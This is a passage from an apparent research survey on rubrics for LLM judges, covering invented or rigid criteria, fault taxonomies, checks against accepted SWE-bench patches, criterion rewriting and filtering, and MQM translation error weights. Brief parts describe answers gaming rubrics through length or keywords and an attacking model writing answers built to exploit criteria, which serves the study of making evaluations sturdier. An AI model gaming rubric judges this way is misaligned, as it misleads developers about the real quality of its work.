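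Later work narrows that conclusion. The 2024 judges never saw a reference answer, the part of the guidance that mattered most in Lin's experiment. Correlation also can't reveal that a judge is consistently too harsh, because subtracting the same number of points from every score doesn't change the correlation. Sunkavalli found that twelve judges had similar correlations with human essay scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A rubric could therefore make a judge much stricter or more lenient without changing the correlation measured in the 2024 study.

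## When the rubric itself contains the invented requirement

A rubric's author can add a requirement that the task never made, and a judge that applies the rubric faithfully will then penalize answers that don't meet it. Unlike a phantom criterion, this requirement is stated in the rubric, but the answer loses the same points. The error is also harder to notice, because studies that compare judges with people usually give both the same rubric. A careful person therefore rejects the answer too, and the judge's verdict counts as correct.

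*RubricBench* (2026) separates the rubric's faults from the judge's by changing only the rubric. People using rubrics written by human annotators picked the better of two answers 92.0% of the time. With rubrics written by Gemini, their accuracy fell to 61.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini's accuracy as a judge fell from 83.0% to 54.0% with the same change of rubrics. A better judge would not have fixed this, since people also did badly with Gemini's rubrics.

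### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, set out to describe faults in rubrics without reference to any judge. Three experts criticized 85 rubrics from five sources, some written by people and some by models, and revised their list of faults until further rubrics added nothing new. The latest version has nine:

- Subjective language: a criterion uses a word such as "clear" without defining it.
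- Ungrounded verification: the judge must check a fact but gets no answer key, source or procedure.
- Non-atomic: one criterion combines several requirements and allows no partial credit.
- Missing criteria: no criterion covers something the task requires.
- Rigid: a criterion is stricter or narrower than the task.
- Redundant criteria: two criteria score the same behavior.
- Hackability: an answer can earn top marks through length, keywords or the number of items.
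- Misaligned: a criterion grades the wrong objective or assumes something false about the task.
- Miscalibrated weighting: minor criteria can make up for failing the main one.

Rigid and misaligned criteria are the ones that add requirements. The paper's instructions for annotators still define them together and give four signs. The rubric may award points for something the user didn't request. It may assume a context that the request doesn't mention, such as a particular country's law or a particular audience. It may deduct points for good practice, such as admitting uncertainty. Or it may require one tool, method or format when others would do. A requirement isn't a fault if the user imposed it or a reader could reasonably infer it from the request.

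The paper's example of a bad rubric is for a haiku about winter. The rubric gives five points for at least five academic citations and five for a reference list in APA format, so a perfect haiku scores zero. The example of a good rubric is for Python code that parses CSV, a plain-text format for tables. It gives five points for correct parsing, three for handling commas inside quotation marks and two for a brief usage example, and it does not require a particular library.

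The good example arguably has the same fault on a smaller scale. The user asked for code and did not mention a usage example, yet a correct parser without one scores only 8 out of 10. Programmers often like to see a usage example, so an annotator could call the requirement a reasonable inference. An earlier version of the paper treated rigid and misaligned criteria as one fault, and annotators agreed on that fault less often than on any other, in 80% of pairwise comparisons.

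That earlier version also compared the rubrics' faults with how well judges using them matched human preferences. Rubrics averaged 3.66 types of fault when the judge disagreed with people and 3.15 when it agreed. The correlation was only 0.16, so the number of faults is a weak predictor of how well a particular rubric will work.

### Planting faults in clean rubrics

To test whether a program could identify these faults, Qi and colleagues planted them in clean rubrics. For eight of the nine types, they compared 60 altered rubrics with the originals. For a rigid fault, they had a model rewrite a criterion so that it kept the original requirement but demanded one exact phrase, format, order, length or method. For a misaligned fault, the model replaced the criterion with one that sounded relevant but graded something the task didn't require. For a missing-criterion fault, they deleted a criterion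 without using a model.

The researchers then measured 17 signals of quality, which cover four aspects of a rubric:

- Necessity: a panel votes on whether each criterion is essential to the task.
- Relevance: each criterion gets a rating for how closely it relates to the task.
- Focus: the signals record what share of the rubric concerns the core of the task, and what share is general, background or irrelevant.
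- Composition: the signals count the criteria, sort them into good, doubtful and bad, and look for duplicates.

The panel's votes become a content validity ratio, a measure from educational and psychological testing. In its usual form, if n of N panelists call a criterion essential, the ratio is:

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The score is 1 if every panelist calls the criterion essential, −1 if none does, and above zero if a majority does. The panelists here are five personas played by GPT-5.5, so three votes give a score of 0.2.

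The table shows the average change, in standard deviations, after the researchers altered about half of a rubric's criteria. The last column gives the change in the number of criteria.

| Planted fault | Necessity | Relevance | Number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | −2.04 | −0.38 | No clear change |
| Misaligned | −1.85 | −0.59 | No clear change |
| Hackable | −2.83 | −1.94 | No clear change |
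| Redundant | No clear change | No clear change | +7.3 |
| Missing | No clear change | No clear change | −7.3 |
| Non-atomic | No clear change | No clear change | −3.9 |

A rigid criterion remains almost as relevant as the one it replaced, but the panel no longer considers it essential. This result held when two Claude models and a Gemini model replaced GPT-5.5. A reviewer looking for invented requirements should therefore ask of each criterion whether an answer could be good without meeting it, because asking only whether the criterion is on topic will miss most of them.

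Qi and colleagues' probe, a classifier that used these signals, identified the type of fault in 75.0% of cases. A frontier model that read the rubric and named the fault directly was right in 56.7%. The probe had an advantage, because it compared each faulty rubric with the clean original, while the model saw only the faulty one. Seven missing criteria are easy to spot with the original at hand, but a developer with a new rubric has no clean original.

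The necessity votes would still help that developer. A randomly chosen rubric with rigid faults had a lower average vote than a randomly chosen clean one about 85% of the time, even when the two were for different tasks. But half the criteria in each faulty rubric were faulty. One bad criterion among ten would barely change the average, so the votes on individual criteria would be more useful, though some of the criteria they flag will be legitimate extras.

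### Weights that run backwards

A rubric's author can also give too much weight to a requirement that the task does contain. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a memo on whether to freeze something called Palisade for external review. The bad rubric gives five points each for the filename, an error figure and clear headings, but only one for the right recommendation. A memo that makes the wrong recommendation and gets everything else right scores 15 out of 16, or 94%. The good rubric gives five points for the recommendation, three for the figure and one for the filename, so the same memo scores 44%.

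Qi and colleagues examined 48 expert-written rubrics from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a command line. In 10 of the 48, the criteria that mattered less, as judged again by the panel of five GPT-5.5 personas, carried more weight. But an expert may give a filename a high weight because another program will reject the file if the name is wrong, and the panel might not know that. The finding is a good reason to review those 10 rubrics, but it does not establish that the experts were wrong. Preference labels offer a way to test methods for setting weights.

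### Running a known good solution through the rubric

A developer can check a rubric by using it to grade a solution known to be good and inspecting every criterion the solution fails. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) did this kind of grading on a large scale in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each with a patch (a set of code changes) that the project had accepted as the solution. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the project's code as it stood before the change and wrote about ten criteria, weighted from 1 to 3, without seeing the accepted patch. GPT-5.4 then judged patches from the problem description and the changed lines, without running the code or seeing the rest of the project.

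The accepted patches scored 0.814 on average. Only 59 of the 500 met every criterion, and 47 scored below 0.5. An accepted patch can fail a criterion because the task doesn't require it, because the patch does fall short, or because the judge is wrong. The scores alone don't show which cause applies, and Gerek and colleagues examined only selected cases, so they do not estimate how common each cause is.

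One of these cases, django-10914, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asks for a default permission of 0o644 on uploaded files, which lets the owner change a file and everyone else read it. The accepted patch changes one line in the settings. The second patch in the table makes the same change and adds two passages to a user guide.

| Criterion | Weight | Accepted patch | Patch with guide |
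|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the default to 0o644 | 3 | met | met |
| Leaves unrelated files alone | 2 | met | not met |
| Updates the default in the settings documentation | 2 | not met | not met |
| Corrects the documentation's account of the old behavior | 1 | not met | not met |
| Updates the test for the default | 2 | not met | not met |
| Applies 0o644 by default to both kinds of upload | 3 | met | not met |
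| Still applies a permission that the user has chosen | 3 | met | not met |
| Both kinds of upload end up with 0o644 | 3 | met | not met |
| Still lets the user turn the feature off | 2 | met | not met |
| Score | 21 | 16/21 = 0.76 | 3/21 = 0.14 |

The accepted patch fails the three criteria about documentation and tests. These would be good additions, but the project accepted the patch without them. Claude's instructions limited such criteria to a weight of 1, yet two of the three have a weight of 2. Claude was also instructed to write only criteria that any correct solution could satisfy. Evidently, a model can add unnecessary requirements to a rubric even when directly instructed not to.

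The gap between the two patches comes mostly from the judge. The last four criteria depend entirely on the settings line, which has the same effect in both patches, so the verdicts on them should match. Twelve of the fourteen patches made an equivalent change to the settings, and they scored between 0.14 and 0.81. The patch with the highest score also edited two documentation files. Four of the twelve changed only the settings; three of them scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

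Gerek and colleagues attribute this to the judge's misreading, but the rubric probably contributed. The last four criteria concern how the upload code uses the setting, and the judge didn't have access to that code. Two of them, about the permission on both kinds of upload, are nearly identical, so a single misreading removes 6 of the 21 points.

In another Django case, the check exposes an arguable requirement in the rubric. An impossibly large year crashed a date form. The rubric requires the corrected code to return the same kind of text as it does for other invalid dates. The accepted patch returns "0-0-0" instead, so it fails two criteria and scores 0.77. The benchmark's tests require "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. None of the fifteen submitted patches passed these tests, although the judge gave nine of them a perfect score. The issue left open what the code should return,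 and whoever wrote the tests chose a different answer from the model that wrote the rubric.

Checking a rubric against a single reference solution can't expose every invented requirement, because the solution will pass any criterion that describes its own method. In the rubric for a third Django issue, about how a database query groups its results, two criteria describe the accepted patch's mechanism, so the patch meets both. These criteria carry 6 of the rubric's 24 points, so a correct patch that used another mechanism would lose a quarter of the points.

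Invented requirements seem to appear in other rubrics too. Among submitted patches that passed the benchmark's tests, those that resembled the accepted patch had an average rubric score of 0.872, and the rest averaged 0.777. The difference was largest for criteria about which files and functions to change. Grading a second correct solution that works differently would catch some of these criteria.

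Despite their faults, the rubrics were useful for ranking. When Gerek and colleagues compared pairs of patches for the same task, one that passed the tests and one that failed them, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time. An unnecessary criterion that every patch fails lowers all the scores without changing their order, but it can keep a patch from reaching a required threshold.

### Missing criteria

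A rubric can also leave out something the task requires. In the RIFT paper's example, the user wants a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling. A 900-word email with no subject line could get full marks. Scoring a good reference solution can't reveal this fault, because the solution loses no points for a missing criterion. Scoring a deliberately bad solution might, if it breaks the omitted requirement and still scores well.

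*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) examined whether models omit criteria because they never think of them or because they discard them. The tasks involved due diligence, the checks that lawyers and advisers make before a company is bought or a contract is signed. Experts had written 58 to 73 criteria for each of the four test tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task after searching the documents in several ways, such as by contract provision and by names that appear in more than one document.

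The candidates covered 87.6% of the expert criteria on average. When they were ranked without the expert rubric, the top 60 covered only 34.9%, whereas 60 candidates chosen using the expert rubric kept the full 87.6%. The model had therefore written about four fifths of the expert criteria missing from the top 60, but the ranking placed them too low. It had never written the rest.

The ranking method explains much of the loss. It scores each candidate by its similarity to its five nearest neighbors, so if the model wrote many versions of a requirement, they all rank high, while an important requirement that appears only once ranks low. Karkehabadi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A rubric that the same model wrote in a single call covered about 78% of the expert criteria, more than twice as much as the top 60, though the paper does not give that rubric's length. The gap may therefore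 be due to poor ranking, and a better method could close much of it.

Generating more candidates also brings in more criteria the experts did not choose. On one development task, only 22% to 40% of the candidates from each kind of search matched an expert criterion. Some of the others may be sensible points the experts overlooked, and some may be invented requirements. Because the expert rubric is the study's standard, the results can't distinguish between the two. The same model also judged the matches, and no person checked them.

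### Criteria written by models

Models and experts seem to write different kinds of bad criteria. In the earlier version of the RIFT paper, annotators found rigid or misaligned criteria in 63.2% of the human-written rubrics but only 20.0% of the model-written ones. Subjective language was more common in the model-written rubrics (86.7% against 52.6%). The samples were probably small, since the percentages are consistent with 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, and the two groups came from different benchmarks. Some of the human-written rubrics came from ResearchRubrics, in which Sharma and colleagues deliberately included implicit requirements, and some annotators may have considered these too strict.

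Chen and colleagues are more critical of models in their survey of rubrics. They report that model-written rubrics favor surface features such as format and length and neglect implicit constraints such as safety and whether the task is feasible. They also cite a result from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) in which model-written rubrics made a judge less accurate. On a benchmark called JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 55.6% of cases without a rubric and 42.9% with one that a model had written without special guidance.

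Advice to rubric writers may encourage invented requirements. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a model should fail half of the criteria, so that the rubric is hard enough to separate good models from better ones. But if the answers are already good, a writer can easily reach that failure rate by adding demands the user never made.

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) used a method called GER-Eval, in which five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote their own criteria for four kinds of text and then applied them. Depending on the model, task and prompt, between 20% and 100% of a model's distinct criteria matched one that people had written for the same task. GPT-4o's criteria for summaries of biomedical papers included "engagement", an odd requirement for a technical summary.

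The models applied their own criteria fairly consistently, but other models did not always interpret those criteria the same way. With Llama's criteria, agreement between the judges (intraclass correlation) was 0.73 to 0.81 for replies in casual conversation. For the biomedical summaries, it was never above 0.19, whether Llama or GPT-4o had written the criteria.

Siro and colleagues also tested the judges with criteria that people had written. The judges' scores correlated with human scores at around 0.8 for conversation and between −0.09 and 0.30 for the biomedical summaries. Since the judges did badly on biomedical texts even with human-written criteria, the poor results there can't be blamed on model-written ones.

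Writing a new rubric can change scores more than rerunning the judge. Gerek and colleagues had Claude write three separate rubrics for each of 100 tasks, and the same patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics. This variation was about four times as large as the variation between repeated judgments with one rubric. A developer who writes a single rubric and runs the judge five times will miss the larger variation between rubrics.

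Expert examples can help a model write better rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds expert rubrics for similar questions and shows them to the model before it writes a new one. Rubrics written this way produced scores closer to those from expert rubrics than rubrics written without examples did. A model trained to imitate expert rubrics used similar wording, but its rubrics produced scores further from those of expert rubrics than rubrics written from a prompt with a few examples did.

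## Rewriting unclear criteria: more consensus, no gain with humans

A criterion can also fail because its wording is ambiguous. When judges disagree about a criterion, unclear wording is a likely cause, and a developer could have a model rewrite the criterion so that they agree. This requires no new human labels. Han and Kim tested the idea in *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), using five judges and three datasets that people had already scored. Rewriting made the judges agree more with one another on one dataset, but it did not measurably increase their agreement with people on any of the three.

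### Rewriting the most disputed criteria

The three datasets contain different kinds of text:

- SummEval has news summaries, which three experts scored from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Han and Kim used 400 of them.
- HealthBench has medical answers that doctors marked as meeting or not meeting a particular criterion. Han and Kim used 1,000 of these verdicts.
- USR has replies in conversations that draw on a supplied fact. Three annotators rated each of 360 replies on six qualities, such as whether it was engaging.

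The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They started from the guidelines that came with each dataset's human labels. The rewriting then took four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as editor, split the guidelines for SummEval and USR into separate criteria. Together with HealthBench's 34 criteria, which stayed as they were, this gave 75.
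2. The judges applied each criterion to a fifth of the data, with a short reason for every text.
3. For each criterion, a program counted how often the ten possible pairs of judges gave different verdicts. It selected the most disputed criteria, up to five for each quality and never more than half.
4. The editor rewrote each selected criterion once, after seeing the texts that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. Its instructions forbade new concepts. Where possible, the program attached examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

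The judges then scored the remaining four fifths of the data. Han and Kim used human labels only to measure the result, not to choose or rewrite the criteria.

Almost any edit that adds examples or detail might make judges more consistent, so a comparison with the original rubric alone would not show whether picking the disputed criteria helped. Han and Kim built a control rubric in which the same editor rewrote 23 criteria chosen at random from those the program had not selected, to match the 23 rewritten in the other version.

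They also specified nine comparisons in advance, recording them in their own version-control system rather than a public registry. They counted a change in inter-judge agreement as an effect only if alpha moved by at least 0.05 and the 95% interval excluded zero. Because one of nine comparisons can easily look significant by chance, they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

### Results on the three datasets

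The table shows how the scores changed with the disputed criteria rewritten. The brackets hold 95% intervals.

| Dataset | Inter-judge alpha, against the original | Inter-judge alpha, against the control | Human agreement, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
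| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Agreement with humans is measured by macro F1 for HealthBench and by a rank correlation for the other two. SummEval uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of text pairs that judges and experts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau went from 0.501 to 0.494 after the rewriting. If no scores were tied, the judges would have ordered about 75% of pairs as the experts did, both before and after.

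On SummEval, the gain in consensus depended on which criteria were rewritten. Compared with the unedited list, rewriting the disputed criteria raised alpha by 0.090, while rewriting the others as a control raised it by 0.016. Part of this gap is expected, since the control criteria had less disagreement to remove.

The control rubric agreed slightly better with humans on all three datasets. On SummEval, its tau was 0.022 higher, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.043. All three intervals include zero, so the results only hint that rewriting disputed criteria lowered agreement with humans.

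HealthBench was a weak test because the editor rewrote only 5 of its 34 criteria, covering 15% of the verdicts, and none of the five came with examples. The fall in agreement with humans on HealthBench was not significant after adjustment for nine tests (p = 0.155), and neither was the rise in alpha on USR (p = 0.070).

The SummEval result is more informative, because the interval makes a gain in tau much above 0.02 unlikely. But it applies to the average of the five judges' scores, and averaging cancels some individual misreadings. A developer with a single judge might therefore gain more from clearer criteria. Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, so the setup may favor rewrites that Claude models interpret the same way.

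### How judges converge on a reading that raters do not share

Suppose five judges apply the criterion "ready within 45 minutes" to a bean stew that cooks in 40 minutes after soaking overnight. Three judges count the soaking time and mark the criterion unmet. The other two judges and the human raters don't count it, so they mark the criterion met.

| Wording | Pairs of judges that agree | Judges that agree with the raters | Majority verdict |
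|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 10 | 2 of 5 | unmet |
| "Including soaking" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | unmet |
| "Not including soaking" | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | met |

Both rewrites produce perfect consensus among the judges, but only one matches the raters' reading. The editor is given the judges' reasons but no information about the raters, so it may well adopt the reading most judges used. Across many criteria, some rewrites would match the raters' reading and others would not, so the average effect on human agreement could be close to zero. Han and Kim consider this explanation likely but did not test it. They recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, then clarifying them with a few human labels or the original annotation instructions.

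Looking for disagreement among judges also won't reveal a reading that they all share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* contains an example from USR. One criterion requires a reply to use the supplied fact well, but some conversations have no fact. In 18 such cases, the raters always marked the criterion as met, while the classifier Jev marked it as unmet in 16. In one case that the paper quotes, the three language models also marked it as unmet. A search for disputed criteria would probably miss this problem, because judges in Han and Kim's development data agreed more about the use of the supplied fact than about any other quality, with an alpha of 0.785.

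### Examples that people have scored

Other changes to rubrics have brought judges' scores closer to people's. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges of student essays and of chatbots' answers to instructions. People had already scored both sets with the original rubrics. The judges received either those rubrics or edited versions.

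The essays came from three writing tasks, with four or five qualities to score in each, for 13 in total. The edited rubrics added context and three essays with their human scores, one high, one medium and one low. In both versions compared here, the judge scored each quality in a separate call:

| Judge | Average change in tau | Range | Qualities that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.052 | +0.012 to +0.110 | 13 of 13 |
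| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.005 | −0.040 to +0.016 | 5 of 13 |

GPT-4o's gains were all statistically significant. Llama improved significantly on two qualities and got significantly worse on three. On the chatbot answers, the same kind of edit changed tau by +0.007 for GPT-4o and −0.019 for Llama. The examples in that test came from other instructions with different criteria, so they were less informative about the criterion the judge had to apply.

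The essay examples included human scores, which showed the judge where raters set their thresholds. Han and Kim deliberately kept human labels out of their procedure, so their examples showed only where five judges already agreed. This could explain why examples helped GPT-4o but not Han and Kim's panel, although the two studies also used different models and texts.

Explanations may make the examples more useful. The rubrics for an overall essay grade originally came with 10 to 18 examples. Cutting the examples to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on one task and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. Only the examples for the first two tasks came with explanations of their scores. The third rubric was also the only one written for a specific task, so the explanations may not be the cause of the difference.

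Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics tend to reduce agreement with humans, but they base this on a comparison of the three writing tasks, without varying the complexity of any one rubric. On the task with the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o mostly matched people better on the separate qualities than on the overall grade. On the other two, it usually matched them better on the overall grade. The tasks also differ in their essays and human scores, so this is weak evidence about complexity.

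### Dropping criteria instead of rewriting them

Human preferences can also show which criteria to remove. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) began with 1,000 pairs of answers from each of four datasets, where people had already chosen the better answer in each pair. A model listed the qualities on which the paired answers differed, and clustering reduced thousands of suggestions to 20 criteria.

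Some criteria of this kind distinguish between answers but don't predict which one people prefer. For example, the answers in many pairs may differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only half the time. Roy and colleagues therefore kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. This raised the judges' agreement with people on new pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges, two prompts and the four datasets.

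With the same change, inter-judge alpha, measured with a partly different set of judges, fell slightly from 0.531 to 0.499, even though agreement with humans rose. On SummEval, consensus had risen without a gain in agreement with humans.

The 3.6-point gain raised a weak rubric to about the same score as rubrics from five existing methods, which scored between 67.5% and 68.7%. On the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, the repaired rubric still did worse than no rubric.

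Roy and colleagues also tested rewriting criteria, this time to make them harder to exploit. An attacking model wrote answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. A repair model then edited the criteria, for instance by listing things not to reward or by capping the score. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but the judges' agreement with human preferences barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%.

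Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, remove criteria without using human labels. An earlier filter had kept a criterion only if every judge gave the same verdict on every output. If each of K judges independently makes a mistake with probability ε, the chance that the judges agree on all M outputs is:

P(criterion survives) = [(1 − ε)ᴷ + εᴷ]ᴹ

With three judges that are right 95% of the time and 15 outputs, only about 10% of criteria would survive. *CalibratedRubric* replaces this rule with a score:

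measurability = (outputs on which all judges agree + 1) / (all outputs + 2)

The strictest version tested keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80. With 10 outputs, it keeps a criterion if all the judges agree on 9 of them (a score of 10/12, or 0.83) but drops it if they agree on only 8 (a score of 0.75).

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised the judges' kappa with people from 0.604 to 0.743. This large gain comes from grading fewer criteria and doesn't require any verdict to improve. Suppose a judge matches people 95% of the time on eight criteria and 55% of the time on two. Its average is 87%, and deleting the last two criteria raises it to 95%. If one of them was "contains no peanut", the rubric is now worse for the user because it no longer checks for peanut.

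JudgmentBench also gives limited support for using judges' consensus as a guide. A criterion's measurability correlated at only 0.13 with human agreement on it. Individual judges marked 56% to 63% of criteria as met, while people marked 47%, and the filter did not fully remove this leniency. Chen and colleagues describe the benchmark's panel as a mix of people and language models, so human judgments may have influenced the filter too.

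The seemingly stronger results on financial reports measure agreement between judges, because a language model produced the reference labels. Kappa rose from 0.851 to 0.971 on one group of tasks, where the filter kept 286 of the 624 criteria.

### When a rewritten rubric does worse than the original

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric. It tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on four sets of outputs that experts had already graded: school essays, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, long biology answers and agents' attempts to order DNA.

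The table shows the five judges' average error. An error of 10% means a judge's scores differed from the experts' by a tenth of the scale on average.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric in one call | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| Rubric split into weighted subcriteria | 15.6% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
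| One call per required item | not tested | not tested | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Prompt tuned automatically on synthetic examples | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The model that rewrote the rubric was told to make it clearer and more structured, with an evaluator role, concrete rules and examples of difficult cases. On average, the rewritten rubric was no better than the original on any of the four sets. On harmful requests it was far worse, and four of the five judges had almost identical errors, of 43.6% or 43.7%. Different models rarely have such similar errors, so the rewritten rubric probably contained a fault, such as a rule that pushed most responses to the same score.

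Judging each required item in a separate call reduced the average error on biology answers, mainly because it helped the weaker judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. There were only 48 answers, so GPT-4.1's increase could easily be noise.

Dev and colleagues recommend the original rubric in a single call as the default, and they emphasize that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction is relative to weaker models using the same rubric, so it shows the benefit of a better judge. The table's comparison of methods is the relevant evidence about wording.

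### Scale levels that judges take literally

A clear scale level can still lead judges to score differently from humans. The factuality scale in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has four levels, and the top two are "entirely accurate" and "mostly accurate". Human raters gave the top level to 50 of 120 answers, while Jev gave it to 12 of the 118 answers it scored.

A literal reading of "entirely" could explain this, since one small error would then rule out the top level. One answer stated that LED televisions use light-emitting diodes to create images. Two of the three human raters chose "entirely accurate", but every judge chose "partially accurate", two levels lower. One judge's explanation was that these televisions are LCD screens with LED backlighting. That is correct, so the answer did not meet the top level as worded. A developer who wants to catch false statements might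 reasonably prefer the judges' verdict, although it lowers agreement with the human raters.

Jev matched the human label less often on the 23 answers with a unanimous rating (17.4%) than on the 95 others (46.3%). If careless or inconsistent raters were the explanation, the judges should have done better where raters agreed.

The same pattern appears in essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. The rubric describes the highest of five levels as "native-like facility". Human raters gave 36.3% of their scores at the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each gave at most 4.2%. The trained raters may have learned to compare these students with other learners, a convention that the level descriptions do not mention.

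The judges did better where the levels named features that a reader can point to:

| Quality | How the levels describe it | Judges' exact matches | A human rater's exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "Some errors", "minimal errors" | 0.4–19.0% | 50.4% |
| Cohesion | Reference words, transitions, overlap of ideas | 35.8–44.6% | 45.3% |

This suggests describing levels by observable features, but the study didn't test whether rewriting the descriptions would change the scores. Grammar and cohesion also differ in ways other than how their levels are described. The descriptions alone are a less likely explanation because a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, used the same ones and matched the essay scores 51.0% of the time across all qualities, about as often as a human rater did (51.4%).

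In another case, rewording could not have solved the problem. Human raters and judges scored two sets of conversations on the same three-level scale for how engaging a reply is. In the first set, 59.4% of the human ratings were at the top level, and the judges scored about 0.7 to 1.0 levels too low. In the second, 34.7% were at the top level, and the judges scored at most 0.3 levels too low. Adding one level to every score raised each judge's accuracy on the first set from at most 26.7% to at least 69.5%, but lowered it on the second. Because the scale's wording is the same for both sets, it can't show which one needs the correction, but a small sample of human scores would.

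### Changes with measured support

Among changes to the rubric's text, adding examples with human scores has the best support, though the evidence comes from one judge scoring essays. Han and Kim also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that concrete examples helped on research reports, while having a model elaborate the criteria reduced human agreement.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call has wider support. In Huynh and colleagues' test on chatbot answers, separate calls raised tau from 0.167 to 0.464 for GPT-4o and from 0.166 to 0.445 for Llama. Judges that saw all the questions at once tended to answer yes, much like the smaller judge in Zhang, Li and colleagues' study of batching. On essays, the average gain was only 0.003 for GPT-4o and 0.028 for Llama.

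Requesting an explanation before the verdict does not always help. In Han and Kim's experiment, HealthBench's official judge prompt, which includes such a request, had a macro F1 0.062 lower than the plain criteria (95% interval 0.035 to 0.088). The two prompts also differ in other ways, so the explanation may not have caused the drop.

It is also sensible to avoid criteria that an answer meets by not doing something, although the evidence for this is a single case. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response broke this rule, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also wrongly marked it as met, without giving a reason. This criterion was not among those selected by disagreement for rewriting, so the experiment doesn't show whether a positive wording would have helped.

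None of these studies tested the instruction "do not add requirements" on its own in a judge's prompt. Han and Kim gave a similar instruction only to the editor, and RuVerBench gave one only to its human annotators. A proper test would add only that sentence to the prompt and report false rejections and false acceptances separately, to distinguish better judgment from greater leniency.

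## Translation: judges match humans better on major errors than on minor ones

A rubric can define every criterion clearly without specifying how much each failure should lower the score. Researchers who evaluate machine translation have worked on this problem for more than a decade. They have collected large sets of human labels that include the severity of every error, so we can compare judges with people separately on major and minor errors.

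### How MQM charges for errors

Many of these labels follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. An annotator reads the original text and the translation, highlights each error, and gives it a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then adds up the charges, and a higher total means a worse translation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the weights that later studies commonly use:

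| Severity | Charge |
|---|---|
| Major: an actual translation or grammar error | 5 |
| Minor: a smaller imperfection | 1 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Neutral: the annotator's personal preference | 0 |
| A passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |

Annotators can use the neutral level to record a preference without lowering the score. Punctuation errors carry a small penalty because details such as the style of a quotation mark don't change the meaning. A missing comma that changes the meaning is a major error and carries the full penalty of 5.

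To choose the weights, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in translations from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly machine-translation competition. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, resampling the data to see how much the ranking of systems changed. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. They therefore chose the ratio for how well it ranks systems, without asking readers whether one major error bothers them as much as five minor ones.

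They also left out the "critical" level that many MQM schemes include, because its definition often depends on context and they expected annotators to apply it subjectively. As a result, a mistranslated allergy warning gets the same penalty as any other major error.

Suppose two systems translate a two-sentence food label. Translation A turns "contains peanuts" into "contains no peanuts" and is otherwise perfect. Translation B gets the warning right but has three clumsy phrases in each sentence.

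| Weights | Charge for A | Charge for B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major 5, minor 1 | 5 | 6 | A |
| Major 10, minor 1 | 10 | 6 | B |
| Critical 25, minor 1 | 25 | 6 | B |
| Major errors only | 5 | 0 | B |

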